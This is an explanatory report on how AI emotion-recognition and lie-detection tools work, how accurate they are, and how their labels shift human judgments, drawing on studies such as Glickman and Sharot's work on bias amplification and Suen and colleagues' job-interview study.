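# What happens to human judgment when AI helps us read other people

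## What does it mean for an AI to read other people for us?

An AI reads a person for us when it takes in their face, voice, writing or body signals and guesses what they feel, what they intend or whether they are lying. Guessing feelings in this way is called emotion recognition. Companies sell such systems to call centres and employers, and people paste a friend's message into a chatbot to ask what the friend meant. In each case, the guess is shown to someone who would have formed an opinion anyway, and this report is about how the guess affects that opinion.

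iOCO's *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026) describes AuthentIQ, a voice-analysis product that the Johannesburg company resells. It displays a client's emotions on a call-centre agent's screen while the client talks. The idea is at least a decade old. In 2016, MIT News reported on Cogito, whose software tracked the voices of callers and agents live and offered feedback. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents* describes software that converts more than 200 acoustic signals into coaching tips within a few hundred milliseconds and alerts supervisors to calls that need them. Both product descriptions come from sellers, so they show what the products are for but very little about how well they work.

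Suppose the screen labels the customer "angry." The agent is the judge, because they have to form an opinion of the customer, who is the target. The label is a machine cue.

### From a feeling to an action

The customer's anger leads to the agent's response in five steps. The anger produces an outward signal, software turns the signal into a score, a display turns the score into a cue, the agent forms an opinion, and the agent acts.

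People can be furious and sound calm, so a reading can go wrong before any software runs. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own feelings with the labels that outside observers gave the same recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For 273 unacted monologues, agreement was −0.04 on how excited or calm the speaker was and 0.30 on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was. Agreement was much higher for acted conversations (0.56 and 0.78), though those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which probably helped. Low agreement could mean that the feeling never showed or that the observers missed it. Still, the low agreement on excitement is awkward for a telephone tool, because the voice mostly conveys excitement, while the words convey pleasantness. A more hopeful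 finding from the same paper is that models predicted speakers' own pleasantness ratings fairly well, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, when the content mattered personally to the speaker. A complaint about a lost payment may well matter in that way.

The software then produces a score. For faces, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps: the software finds and tracks a face, follows the movement of landmarks on it, and sorts the pattern into a category such as anger or surprise. It typically learns the sorting from examples that people have labelled, so it largely learns what an onlooker would say. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) illustrates this with a model that described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.86 to onlookers' annotations in one study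 and 0.69 to the participants' own reports in another. The participants reported their feelings only after the robot had finished handing things over, so faulty memory may account for part of the gap.

Somebody has to decide how a score becomes a cue. The commercial program tested in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) produces a separate score for each emotion in each frame of video, so the researchers had to devise a rule for selecting one emotion. A call-centre designer has to do the same, and once the rule has put the word "angry" on the screen, a score that barely passed the threshold looks identical to one that passed it easily. The label also depends on which emotions are on the list. If there are six, a customer who is merely in a hurry will be labelled with one of them.

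The agent then has to interpret the cue. Anchoring happens when a first number or label influences a later judgment. For example, an agent who has read "angry" may hear irritation in the next sentence. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The same agent could plausibly show both automation bias and algorithm aversion within a few hours.

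In the last step, someone acts on the reading, and even a correct reading can lead to a bad action. iOCO suggests that agents can use the display to defuse tension or to spot the right moment to close a deal, and the customer might welcome the first and resent the second. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that people can use an accurate understanding of others' thoughts and feelings kindly or cruelly. Acting on a reading can also distort the evidence for it. An agent who starts soothing a customer who was only in a hurry may well make the customer angry, and the record of the call will then appear to confirm the label. Human oversight, meaning a person's duty and ability to check, correct or stop an AI system, is the usual answer to errors at any of these steps, but it depends on the agent having some basis for an opinion besides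 the cue.

### Feelings, lies and plans

iOCO markets one kind of voice analysis for customer service, fraud detection and hiring. Those uses call for different readings, and the readings differ in how anyone could ever check them.

An emotion is something the target has now, so the natural way to check a reading of it is to ask them. *Faking It Isn't Making It* notes that databases of facial expressions often lack these self-reports, and that some researchers distrust them because people can be biased about their own feelings or lack insight into them. Honesty depends on whether a person believes what they say. An experimenter who told half the participants to lie knows which ones were told to, but an insurer usually doesn't know whether a claimant is lying, and even a false claim can be a sincere mistake. Intent concerns something that hasn't happened yet. The target may change their mind,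 and if a guard turns a traveller away, nobody finds out what the traveller would have done.

Nervousness is not a reliable sign of lying, because honest people also get nervous when a lot depends on being believed. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of decades of lie-detection experiments, found that judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to be convincing and 47% of speakers who did. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that the fear of being disbelieved makes people look like stereotypical liars, whether or not they are lying. A machine that treats stress as evidence of deception would also mistake nervous honest people for liars.

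### How the cue reaches the judge

The call-centre display is imposed on the agent during every call, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a friend's message has requested the cue. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, included both situations in an experiment. One group had no algorithm, one always saw its predictions, and one could choose to see them. Letting people choose makes the groups harder to compare, because those who ask for a lie detector may already have been suspicious.

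Timing also matters. A live visualiser shows its label while the agent is still forming an opinion, when anchoring can influence them most. If the judge records one opinion before seeing the cue and another afterwards, an experimenter can measure the shift. The judge can also compare the machine's answer with their own.

All of this assumes that the AI advises and a human decides. In full delegation, the AI acts on its own reading of people, without a human judging them first. Leyer, Aysolmaz and Iren, in *Acceptance of AI for delegating emotional intelligence* (2021), asked 199 people to imagine presenting to the board of a prospective client. Some could have a colleague read the board's emotions and adjust the slides, while others could have an AI do both. 68.3% delegated to the colleague and 63.2% to the AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with groups of that size. People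 may be more careful in a real meeting, but most people offered the AI didn't seem to find the idea strange.

### Counting right and wrong judgments

Bond and DePaulo's averages illustrate the measures that researchers use. Their judges correctly identified 47% of lies (hits). They believed 61% of true statements and mistook the other 39% for lies (false alarms). Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right.

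The practical meaning of these rates depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. The table applies the same judge to two sets of 1,000 statements, assuming the 47% and 39% rates stay the same in both.

| | Half are lies | One in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in the set | 500 | 100 |
| Hits | 235 | 47 |
| False alarms | 195 | 351 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 60% |
| Accusations that are correct | 55% | 12% |

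In the second set, accuracy goes up while the accusations become nearly worthless. A judge who believed everybody would score 90% there and catch no liars, so a vendor's accuracy figure alone doesn't show how well a tool detects lies. The effect of the share of lies on accuracy also limits what laboratory studies can show, because 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis saw exactly half lies and half truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data in light of that problem.

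AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. If a judge gives three liars suspicion scores of 8, 6 and 3, and three honest people scores of 7, 4 and 2, there are nine ways to pair a liar with an honest person. The liar has the higher score in six of them, so the AUC is six ninths, or 0.67. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites an AUC of 0.67 for an earlier program that looked for fakes among positive hotel reviews. Unaided people do worse. Bond and DePaulo put the average distance between how honest truths and lies appear at 0.24 standard deviations. If both follow bell curves, that gives an AUC of about 0.57.

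Adding two points to all six suspicion scores leaves the AUC at 0.67, but more people will cross any fixed threshold for an accusation. Readiness to accuse is separate from skill at telling liars from honest people. Across the old experiments, the share of statements that judges believed had no relation to how often they were right. A machine cue could therefore make someone much more suspicious without making them any better at telling who is lying.

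### What people manage without help

The 54% comes from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, and later research has found similar results. According to Loconte and colleagues, two later meta-analyses found that lay judges perform no better than chance, and professional experience, such as police work, does not significantly help. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) adds that people differ very little in the skill. The typical experiment is narrow, though. Judges watch strangers for about a minute each, with no evidence to check and usually nothing to gain from being right. Loconte and colleagues report that people can reach around 70% with structured interviewing or systematic scoring of what was said.

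Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains the lean towards belief with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something gives them a reason not to. Since most people are honest most of the time, the habit serves them well. In the steps set out by *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a strong enough trigger, such as a contradiction, raises suspicion. The judge then scrutinises the statement and calls it a lie if the evidence crosses a threshold; otherwise, the judge goes back to believing it. Loconte and colleagues count warnings from third parties among the triggers, and a machine flagging a statement as a lie looks very much like such a warning.

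Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares the theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people have no fixed default and reason from whatever information they have. On this account, a flag is one more piece of evidence. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in many situations, so an experiment in which flags led to more accusations would not by itself decide between them. Bond and DePaulo offer a more social explanation, that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because it means calling someone a liar.

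Whether machines could detect lies better than people depends partly on why people do it poorly, which is disputed. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested two explanations: that people rely on the wrong signs, and that there are few good signs to rely on. Software could help if people are overlooking good signs, but it would have much the same difficulty as people if lying leaves only faint traces. People certainly hold some wrong beliefs about the signs. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026), participants recognised only two of ten verbal signs that do separate lies from truths, though an earlier sample had recognised six.

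People can often recognize emotions from faces, but they do worse when the expressions are spontaneous. Adults correctly name the emotion in about 80% of standard photographs of six emotions, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. Krumhuber and colleagues showed moving faces from 14 databases to 124 people, who got 65% right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. They often mistook fear for surprise. In earlier studies, people recognized 60–80% of posed expressions and anywhere from 15% to 65% of spontaneous ones. These scores count an answer as correct when it matches the database's label, which may not match what the person felt, and researchers disagree about whether faces reliably show feelings at all.

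Accuracy looks lower when readings are checked against what people say they felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts whose writers had marked the emotions in them, and asked strangers to mark the same posts. Both groups chose from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Scores ran from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing an emotion or adding one the writer hadn't marked. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Language models from 2023 and 2024 did better, at 0.40, but still not well.

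A conversation gives more evidence of what someone is thinking and feeling than a post does. In the method that Hodges and colleagues review, a person watches a recording of their own conversation and reports what they were thinking and feeling at set points. Judges then guess what the person reported at each point. The studies find that judges learn more from the words than from body language, though lay people tend to think body language matters more. People who do well on standard tests of nonverbal signals are no better at guessing than anyone else. So if the agent with the visualiser misses part of what the customer says while glancing at the screen, the agent loses useful information about the customer.

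## How accurate are machine readings of emotion and honesty?

How much weight the call-centre agent should give the label depends on how often it is right, and on what counts as "right" for emotions. The software mostly learns from onlookers' labels, so a high accuracy score usually means that the software agrees with onlookers. The score may be only weak evidence that the software can tell what the customer feels.

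### Where the labels come from

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) describe how they built a classifier for faces. They had English speakers in India view 247,292 clips of faces from YouTube and tick every emotion each face seemed to show. Their network takes in up to a second of video at six frames a second, converts each frame into 1,024 numbers that describe the face, tracks how those numbers change, and produces a score for each of 30 labels. Training moves each score towards the share of raters who would choose that label. There were 342,546 ratings, about 1.4 per clip, so for most clips that share came from one person's opinion.

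Researchers use onlookers to label emotions partly because it's convenient. As *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains, hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, and several annotators can rate the same moment to even out their differences. Annotators also judge from outward behaviour, which is all the software has. But if the annotators and the software both mistake a hurried customer for an angry one, the software is scored as correct. More labels of this kind would help the software match onlookers' judgments, but wouldn't show how often those judgments are wrong.

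Researchers who study text have the same habit. According to *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), most text datasets are meant to capture the emotion a writer expressed, and researchers have often asked outside readers to label it. A customer who types "fine, thanks" may express contentment without feeling it.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own emotion labels for customer service messages with those of three outside annotators. It used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of an automated system. The annotators missed some of the customers' annoyance. Of all the messages that either the customer had marked "annoyance" or an annotator had marked "neutral", 11.7% carried both labels. Annotators also saw desire in messages that customers called neutral, with an overlap of 15.0%. A classifier trained on the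 annotators' labels would learn to miss some of the annoyance too.

### How much a face reveals

Better labels would help only if feelings and expressions go together. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that a person is angry is inferring a cause from an effect. This works only if angry people scowl often (reliability) and people who aren't angry scowl rarely (specificity). Both patterns have to hold across different populations and situations (generality). Researchers also need independent evidence that the people they studied were angry (validity).

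Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70–90% as strong evidence, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. By this standard, the evidence that people reliably make the expected expression when they feel an emotion is weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between expression and emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Observations outside the laboratory look similar. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled with the raised cheeks that people associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

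Specificity is harder to assess because most studies don't report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. That rate greatly affects how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers on video calls are angry, and 22 of the angry ones scowl. If 1% of the other 900 also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds nine scowls, and 71% of the scowling customers are angry. If 5% of those 900 scowl, that adds 45, and the figure drops to 33%.

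Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies. Studies of how people there interpret faces give reason for caution about assuming that expressions mean the same thing everywhere. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to express fear.

Everyone in the field has trouble validating readings of emotion, because no bodily measurement can replace the person's own account, and that account is imperfect too. When people are angry, their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same. Adding a sweat sensor to the call-centre software would therefore give it more data but no reliable way to check whether its readings are correct.

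### The case for more regular expressions

Researchers in the basic-emotion tradition, who hold that emotions such as anger and fear have characteristic signals, read much the same evidence more favourably. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, concluded from a meta-analysis that emotions and their predicted expressions are not meaningfully associated. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replied that the association in those data was as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology.

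The reply has a point, but an effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can still be a poor guide to one person. If half the cases involve the emotion and the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68. That is better than the 0.57 that people achieve when telling lies from truths, but someone using faces to tell which of two people is angry would still be wrong about a third of the time.

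Cowen works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software, and his co-authors include Dacher Keltner, a leading defender of the basic-emotion view. Their study is much larger than those in the meta-analyses. The team collected 45,231 recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos and asked the viewers what they had felt. A single American viewer's face predicted the typical feeling a video produced with a correlation of 0.26, and a single Japanese viewer's face with a correlation of 0.14. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers.

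Those figures could be too high or too low for everyday use. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, so ordinary faces may reveal less. But they compared each face with other viewers' reports, and a face may reveal more about its owner's feelings than about other people's. Still, the gap between one face and many suggests that a company might reasonably use averaged readings to find out which part of a video call annoys its customers, but would have little reason to trust the reading of any one customer.

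The two camps now agree on more than their titles suggest. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* found that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear were fairly consistent across cultures, though their intensity and frequency varied.

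Researchers still disagree about which experiments count and how much of the variation is noise around a typical expression rather than a meaningful response to the situation. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* identified 28 kinds of facial expression whose meanings were 63% preserved across six countries. Its participants were mimicking expressions, however, so the result concerns what people take a face to mean. *Faking It Isn't Making It* raises a similar objection to the field's standard photographs. No feeling produced the pose, so nobody can check whether a viewer has read the feeling correctly. Neither side's figures support much confidence in a reading of one face, so the theoretical dispute matters less than it might seem for the agent with a label on the screen.

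### General-purpose models

A company can now show a picture to a general-purpose AI model and ask what the person feels, without needing a specialised classifier. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in February 2025. They used two tests in which the test-taker sees a photograph of someone's eyes and picks one of four words for the person's state of mind. On the older test, GPT-4o averaged 90% and people averaged 71%. On a newer test with more racially varied faces, GPT-4o averaged 83% and people averaged 62%. GPT-4o might have seen the older test during training, but its score fell about as much as the human score on the newer one, so this comparison gives no sign that it had memorised the answers.

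Akben and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could match the best people. They ranked the model's scores and the people's scores from lowest to highest and compared the two at each point. The model was ahead throughout, by about 40 percentage points near the bottom and four or five near the top. But the comparison near the top is between the model's luckiest runs and the most skilled people, whereas a user typically gets an ordinary run. On the newer test, GPT-4o's median run scored 82%, which is better than about nine people in ten but below the 84% needed to reach the top 5%. The older test is harder to interpret because one of the paper's tables lists the model's worst run as 84%, while another lists its third percentile as 77%, and both can't be right.

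Groups of people judged the photographs more accurately than groups of GPT-4o runs. The researchers drew groups of between 5 and 90 people, had each group vote on every photograph, and did the same with separate runs of the model. They estimated that the human groups were 99.8% accurate on the older test and 96.0% on the newer one, compared with 95.9% and 92.4% for the GPT-4o groups. A vote can cancel out people's mistakes because different people make different ones, whereas a model tends to repeat its own. Mixed groups, about nine-tenths human, reached 99.9% on the older test and 97.1% on the newer one.

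The tests favour crowds, however. The older one uses posed faces, so the correct answer is roughly what most people see in the photograph, and a large enough vote will nearly reproduce the answer key. GPT-4o is clearly good at predicting what people see in a pair of eyes. The comparison by Li and colleagues is better evidence that models can get closer to what a person actually feels, because the writers had labelled their own posts. The models beat human readers there too, but by a smaller margin, and both scored much lower.

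Scores also fall on harder tasks. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) tested models on a range of emotion tasks that combine different kinds of input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, beat GPT-4o on all eight reported scores, which suggests that the models are improving. Its scores ranged from 38 to 76 out of 100, so a single figure for "emotion recognition" would hide this variation.

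Researchers have since turned to richer tests. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the emotion someone expresses separately from the emotion the material evokes in its audience. *EmoTrans* (2026) covers how emotions change over time. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) covers appraisal, which is how a person evaluates what is happening to them. A model given the fact that the customer has just lost a payment has much more information than one given only a frown, and newer models seem most likely to improve when they have this kind of context.

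### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A classifier trained on onlookers' labels can also learn their prejudices. If the onlookers see anger more readily in one group's faces, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a test based on the same onlookers' labels will count the biased readings as correct. An overall accuracy score can't reveal this bias, and neither can the difference between GPT-4o's averages on the two eye tests, because the tests used different photographs.

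Some differences in accuracy come from the people being read. Cowen and colleagues found that models trained on American participants predicted Japanese participants' feelings less well than models trained on Japanese participants, and vice versa. Much of the loss arose because the Japanese participants expressed joy, disgust and many other emotions less intensely. Rescaling the expressions within each country greatly improved the predictions. To apply this correction, a system would need the right scale for each customer, and guessing someone's culture from their face would introduce further errors.

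Rescaling wouldn't solve every case. *Mismatching Expressions* compared facial movements and found that autistic people's expressions could look more or less intense than non-autistic people's, depending on the part of the face. Software tuned to non-autistic faces might therefore overestimate the intensity of an autistic customer's expression at the mouth and underestimate it at the brow.

Direct measurements of the software's errors are better evidence of its accuracy than differences in how people express emotion. *Subjectivity in Emotional Perception* (Rokoma, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, cites a review that found error rates varying across racial and demographic groups, though it doesn't give the size of the gaps. The researcher Lauren Rhue found that emotion systems disagree with each other, so the choice of product also matters.

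### Lie detectors

An experimenter can at least know who is lying, but developers still have to find a sign of lying that appears in the text or the face and is reliable beyond their training examples.

Text classifiers learn which features of wording separate the true statements in a collection from the false ones. The program for spotting fake hotel reviews, which had an AUC of 0.67, might have learned that invented reviews contain a lot of enthusiasm about the holiday and little detail about the room. That wouldn't help with an insurance claim, where an honest claimant may have good reason to be brief. A general-purpose language model isn't tied to one collection in this way, but lies may differ only slightly in wording from true statements, and a model that learned from human writing may have picked up people's mistaken beliefs about how liars talk.

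Systems that read faces vary widely in accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early system called Silent Talker detected deception with 43–54% accuracy, no better than people. The developers of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project for screening travellers, adapted the idea. In a test on 32 volunteers, they reported 74% accuracy for deceptive interviewees and 76% for honest ones. Even if those rates held at a real border, the system would wrongly flag about 240 of every 1,000 honest travellers.

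A lie detector's accuracy in tests might well not hold elsewhere, because performance usually drops when conditions change. This happens even with software that only spots facial movements, such as a lowered brow, whereas a lie detector must also interpret them. Barrett and colleagues report that such software agreed with human coders about 99% of the time when its training and test pictures came from the same laboratory collection. Agreement was about 90% on a different collection made under similarly ideal conditions, and it fell below 83% in a 2017 contest using everyday images.

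### A study of real job interviews

Suen and colleagues claim much better results in a real setting. They worked with a Taiwanese company whose applicants answer five questions on video, without a live interviewer. Afterwards, 121 applicants filled in a questionnaire about how far they had promoted themselves honestly, defended themselves honestly, invented or embellished things, and left out damaging facts. The researchers promised confidentiality and kept the answers from the employer. They then trained networks to predict the four questionnaire scores from the applicants' faces and head movements.

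The questionnaire is the study's only measure of the truth. Applicants know things about their own honesty that no observer could, and they had less reason to lie to the researchers than to the company. But someone who lied in the interview and then denied it on the questionnaire would count as honest. The network may have learned to recognize people who admit to exaggerating, and other liars may look different. Suen and colleagues supported the questionnaire by showing that its scores were related to the applicants' personality traits. But they had estimated those traits with another program that reads faces, so this check depends on the kind of technology the study set out to test.

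The networks explained between 79% and 92% of the variation in the four scores, but the way the researchers prepared the videos makes those figures doubtful. They cut each interview of about 15 minutes into 11 five-minute clips, starting a new clip every minute, so neighbouring clips shared four minutes of footage. They then divided the 1,331 clips at random into training, validation and test sets. The researchers don't report keeping each applicant's clips together. If they didn't, almost every applicant in the test set had also appeared in training with the same questionnaire score attached, and the network could do well simply by recognising the person.

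A second test avoids this problem by using 30 new applicants to the same company. The correlations between the networks' estimates and the applicants' answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, so the networks explained roughly 28% to 52% of the variation. This is still a striking result for software that ignores everything the applicant says. But with only 30 people, a measured correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75. The new applicants also faced the same kind of interview in the same country, and Suen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other cultures.

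For comparison, 30 human-resources professionals, all with more than three years of interviewing experience, each rated three applicants from the same 30 videos on the same questionnaire. Their ratings correlated with the applicants' own answers at between −0.26 and 0.15, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size, and they barely agreed with each other.

That fits the long record of people doing badly at lie detection, but the comparison favoured the networks. They had learned from 121 applicants' answers how faces related to scores on this questionnaire, while the interviewers had no such practice. Each interviewer also saw only three people, so a harsh rater and a lenient one could give very different scores to equally honest applicants, which would pull the correlations towards zero. The networks probably did beat these interviewers at predicting questionnaire answers,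 but it is unknown how they would compare with interviewers trained on the same examples.

Suen and colleagues recommend telling applicants about the software and using its estimates to guide follow-up questions, not as conclusions. This is sensible but would be hard to do, because the questionnaire covered the whole interview. A recruiter who saw a high score for invention couldn't tell which of the five answers to ask about.

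## Does an AI's emotion reading change what people see in others?

Suppose the call-centre agent has decided that a customer is in a hurry, and then the screen labels the customer "angry." The agent might go along with the label even though the customer sounds no different to them, which is a changed answer. They might instead start to hear anger in the customer's voice, which is a changed perception. Or, after weeks of such labels, they might become quicker to judge callers angry before any label appears, which is a learned habit.

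Researchers need different experiments to detect these effects. To detect a changed answer, they can ask for an opinion before and after the cue, or compare people who saw the cue with people who didn't. To detect a learned habit, they have to ask people to judge new targets before showing them any cue about those targets. A changed perception is the hardest to establish, because someone who copies the label gives the same answer as someone who now sees the target differently. An agent who has only gone along with the label still has their own opinion to check it against. A learned habit could also affect the agent's judgment on calls where the software shows nothing.

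### Learning a bias from a machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested for a learned habit in three stages. In the first stage, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs of the same person in 50 steps, so they knew which answer was right. They paired every set with one that was equally far toward the opposite emotion, so half the sets were more sad and half were more happy.

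The participants called 53% of the sets more sad. Glickman and Sharot calculated bias as follows:

Bias = (number of "more sad" answers ÷ number of sets) − 0.5

The formula gives 0.03 here. It measures which answer someone favors, not how often they are right. A person who got every set wrong would still call half the sets more sad, so their bias would be zero.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It called 65% of them more sad, so a 3-point bias in the participants' answers had become a 15-point bias. When the researchers trained the network on the right answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

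The network amplified the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent. They were right only 63% of the time, so the faces in a set were a poor guide to the participants' answers. A network trained on such answers can match more of them by leaning towards the more common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, both containing 53% "more sad" answers. The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every set of faces as more sad when they were otherwise random. Commercial emotion software could amplify a small bias in onlookers' labels in the same way.

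In the third stage, 50 new participants judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged another 300 sets in six blocks. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer switched only 4% of the time.

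More importantly, participants increasingly judged sets to be "more sad" before they saw the network's answer to the same set. They gave this answer for 50.7% of sets in the first block and 61.4% in the last, or about 31 of 50 sets for the average participant. The figure across all six blocks was 56.3%. Participants had no answer to copy yet, so they had learned a habit of judging sets as more sad.

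It is less clear that the faces came to look sadder to participants. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was trained for the task, and paid a bonus for good performance. A participant who saw the algorithm answer "more sad" two-thirds of the time might conclude that sad sets were more common, and guess "more sad" when unsure. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from an apparently superior AI in this way can be rational. Their formula gives the same bias whether participants see the faces differently or only guess differently.

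The task is also very different from the agent's. Participants had half a second to average the expressions of 12 faces, while an agent may listen to one person for several minutes. But an agent who gets a label on every call will see far more than 300 labels.

### Why the machine had more influence than people

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants saw 100 sets of faces with earlier participants' answers, then judged ten new sets alone. They called 54.8% of these "more sad", roughly the same bias as the people they had learned from. Another 50 participants then went through the final stage with these human answers. They changed their own answer in 11% of the cases where they disagreed, and the share of their first answers that were "more sad" barely rose, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

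This comparison changed two things at once. The human answers were less biased than the network's, and participants knew the answers came from people. To separate the two, the researchers ran two more groups of 50 and misled them about the source of the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
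| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

When participants saw human answers labelled "AI", they changed their own answers about as often as when they saw the network's real answers, but their first answers drifted less than half as far. The label mainly determined whether people changed an answer on the spot. The drift depended more on the bias in the answers they saw, although the label also affected how quickly the drift grew.

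A company could easily miss this difference if it recorded only how often agents accepted the software's labels. An agent who usually overruled the labels would seem unaffected by them. Yet the participants who thought the network was a person rejected its answer in 83% of disagreements and still picked up some of its bias.

### Accurate advice and unnoticed influence

To find out whether a better AI would improve people's judgment, Glickman and Sharot switched from faces to moving dots. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 points, and one made random errors of about the same size. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

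The accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while the biased one increased their lean to the right from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects were larger when new groups of 50 worked with a single algorithm for five blocks. The algorithm with random errors had no clear effect on bias or accuracy. An agent may therefore learn little from emotion software that makes scattered mistakes, but could pick up the bias of software that consistently labels one kind of caller as angry.

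An algorithm that is always correct gives people the right answer after every attempt, which is an ordinary way to train a skill. The improvement would be harder to reproduce in a call centre, which has no such answers for its callers' feelings.

Participants also misjudged how much the algorithms had influenced them. They said the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers calculated that the two effects were equally large. That comparison is questionable, because it sets an increase in bias against a gain in accuracy, and because participants may have been thinking of how much they trusted each algorithm. But they also rated the biased algorithm as no more influential than the random one, which had barely affected them. This suggests that they did overlook the biased algorithm's influence. Nobody asked participants in the face task the same question,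 so it is unclear whether people are equally unaware of how emotion labels affect them.

In a last experiment, participants looked at six faces, of men and women from three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When they repeated the task, they picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group of 50, who viewed abstract patterns instead, went from 28% to 27%. No AI pictures accompanied the second round of faces, so the earlier ones still influenced participants' choices, at least for the length of an online session. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether such effects last longer.

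### Emotion scores beside a video

*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (Futami, Yanase and colleagues, 2022) tested a setup closer to the call-centre display. Japanese students watched 30-second videos with a deliberately skewed emotion score beside the person on screen.

Students first watched a video without a score. They rated the person's emotions, facial expression, and words and actions, each from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The researchers then divided them into two groups with similar ratings. Both groups watched the video again with scores on the screen, which were lower for one group, and answered the same questions.

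In the first study, 44 students watched a politician attacking her opponents in parliament and rated her emotions 3.2 out of 10 on average. One group then saw scores of about 5 out of 100, and the other saw scores of about 50. In the second study, 36 students watched a cheerful runner talk about finishing second and rated his emotions 8.4 on average. One group then saw scores of about 50, and the other saw scores of about 95. In both studies, the students who saw the lower scores ended up with a more negative impression.

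The changes from the first viewing to the second were less consistent. Students who saw lower scores for the runner became reliably more negative about him, but those who saw higher scores did not become reliably more positive. Neither group reliably changed its view of the politician.

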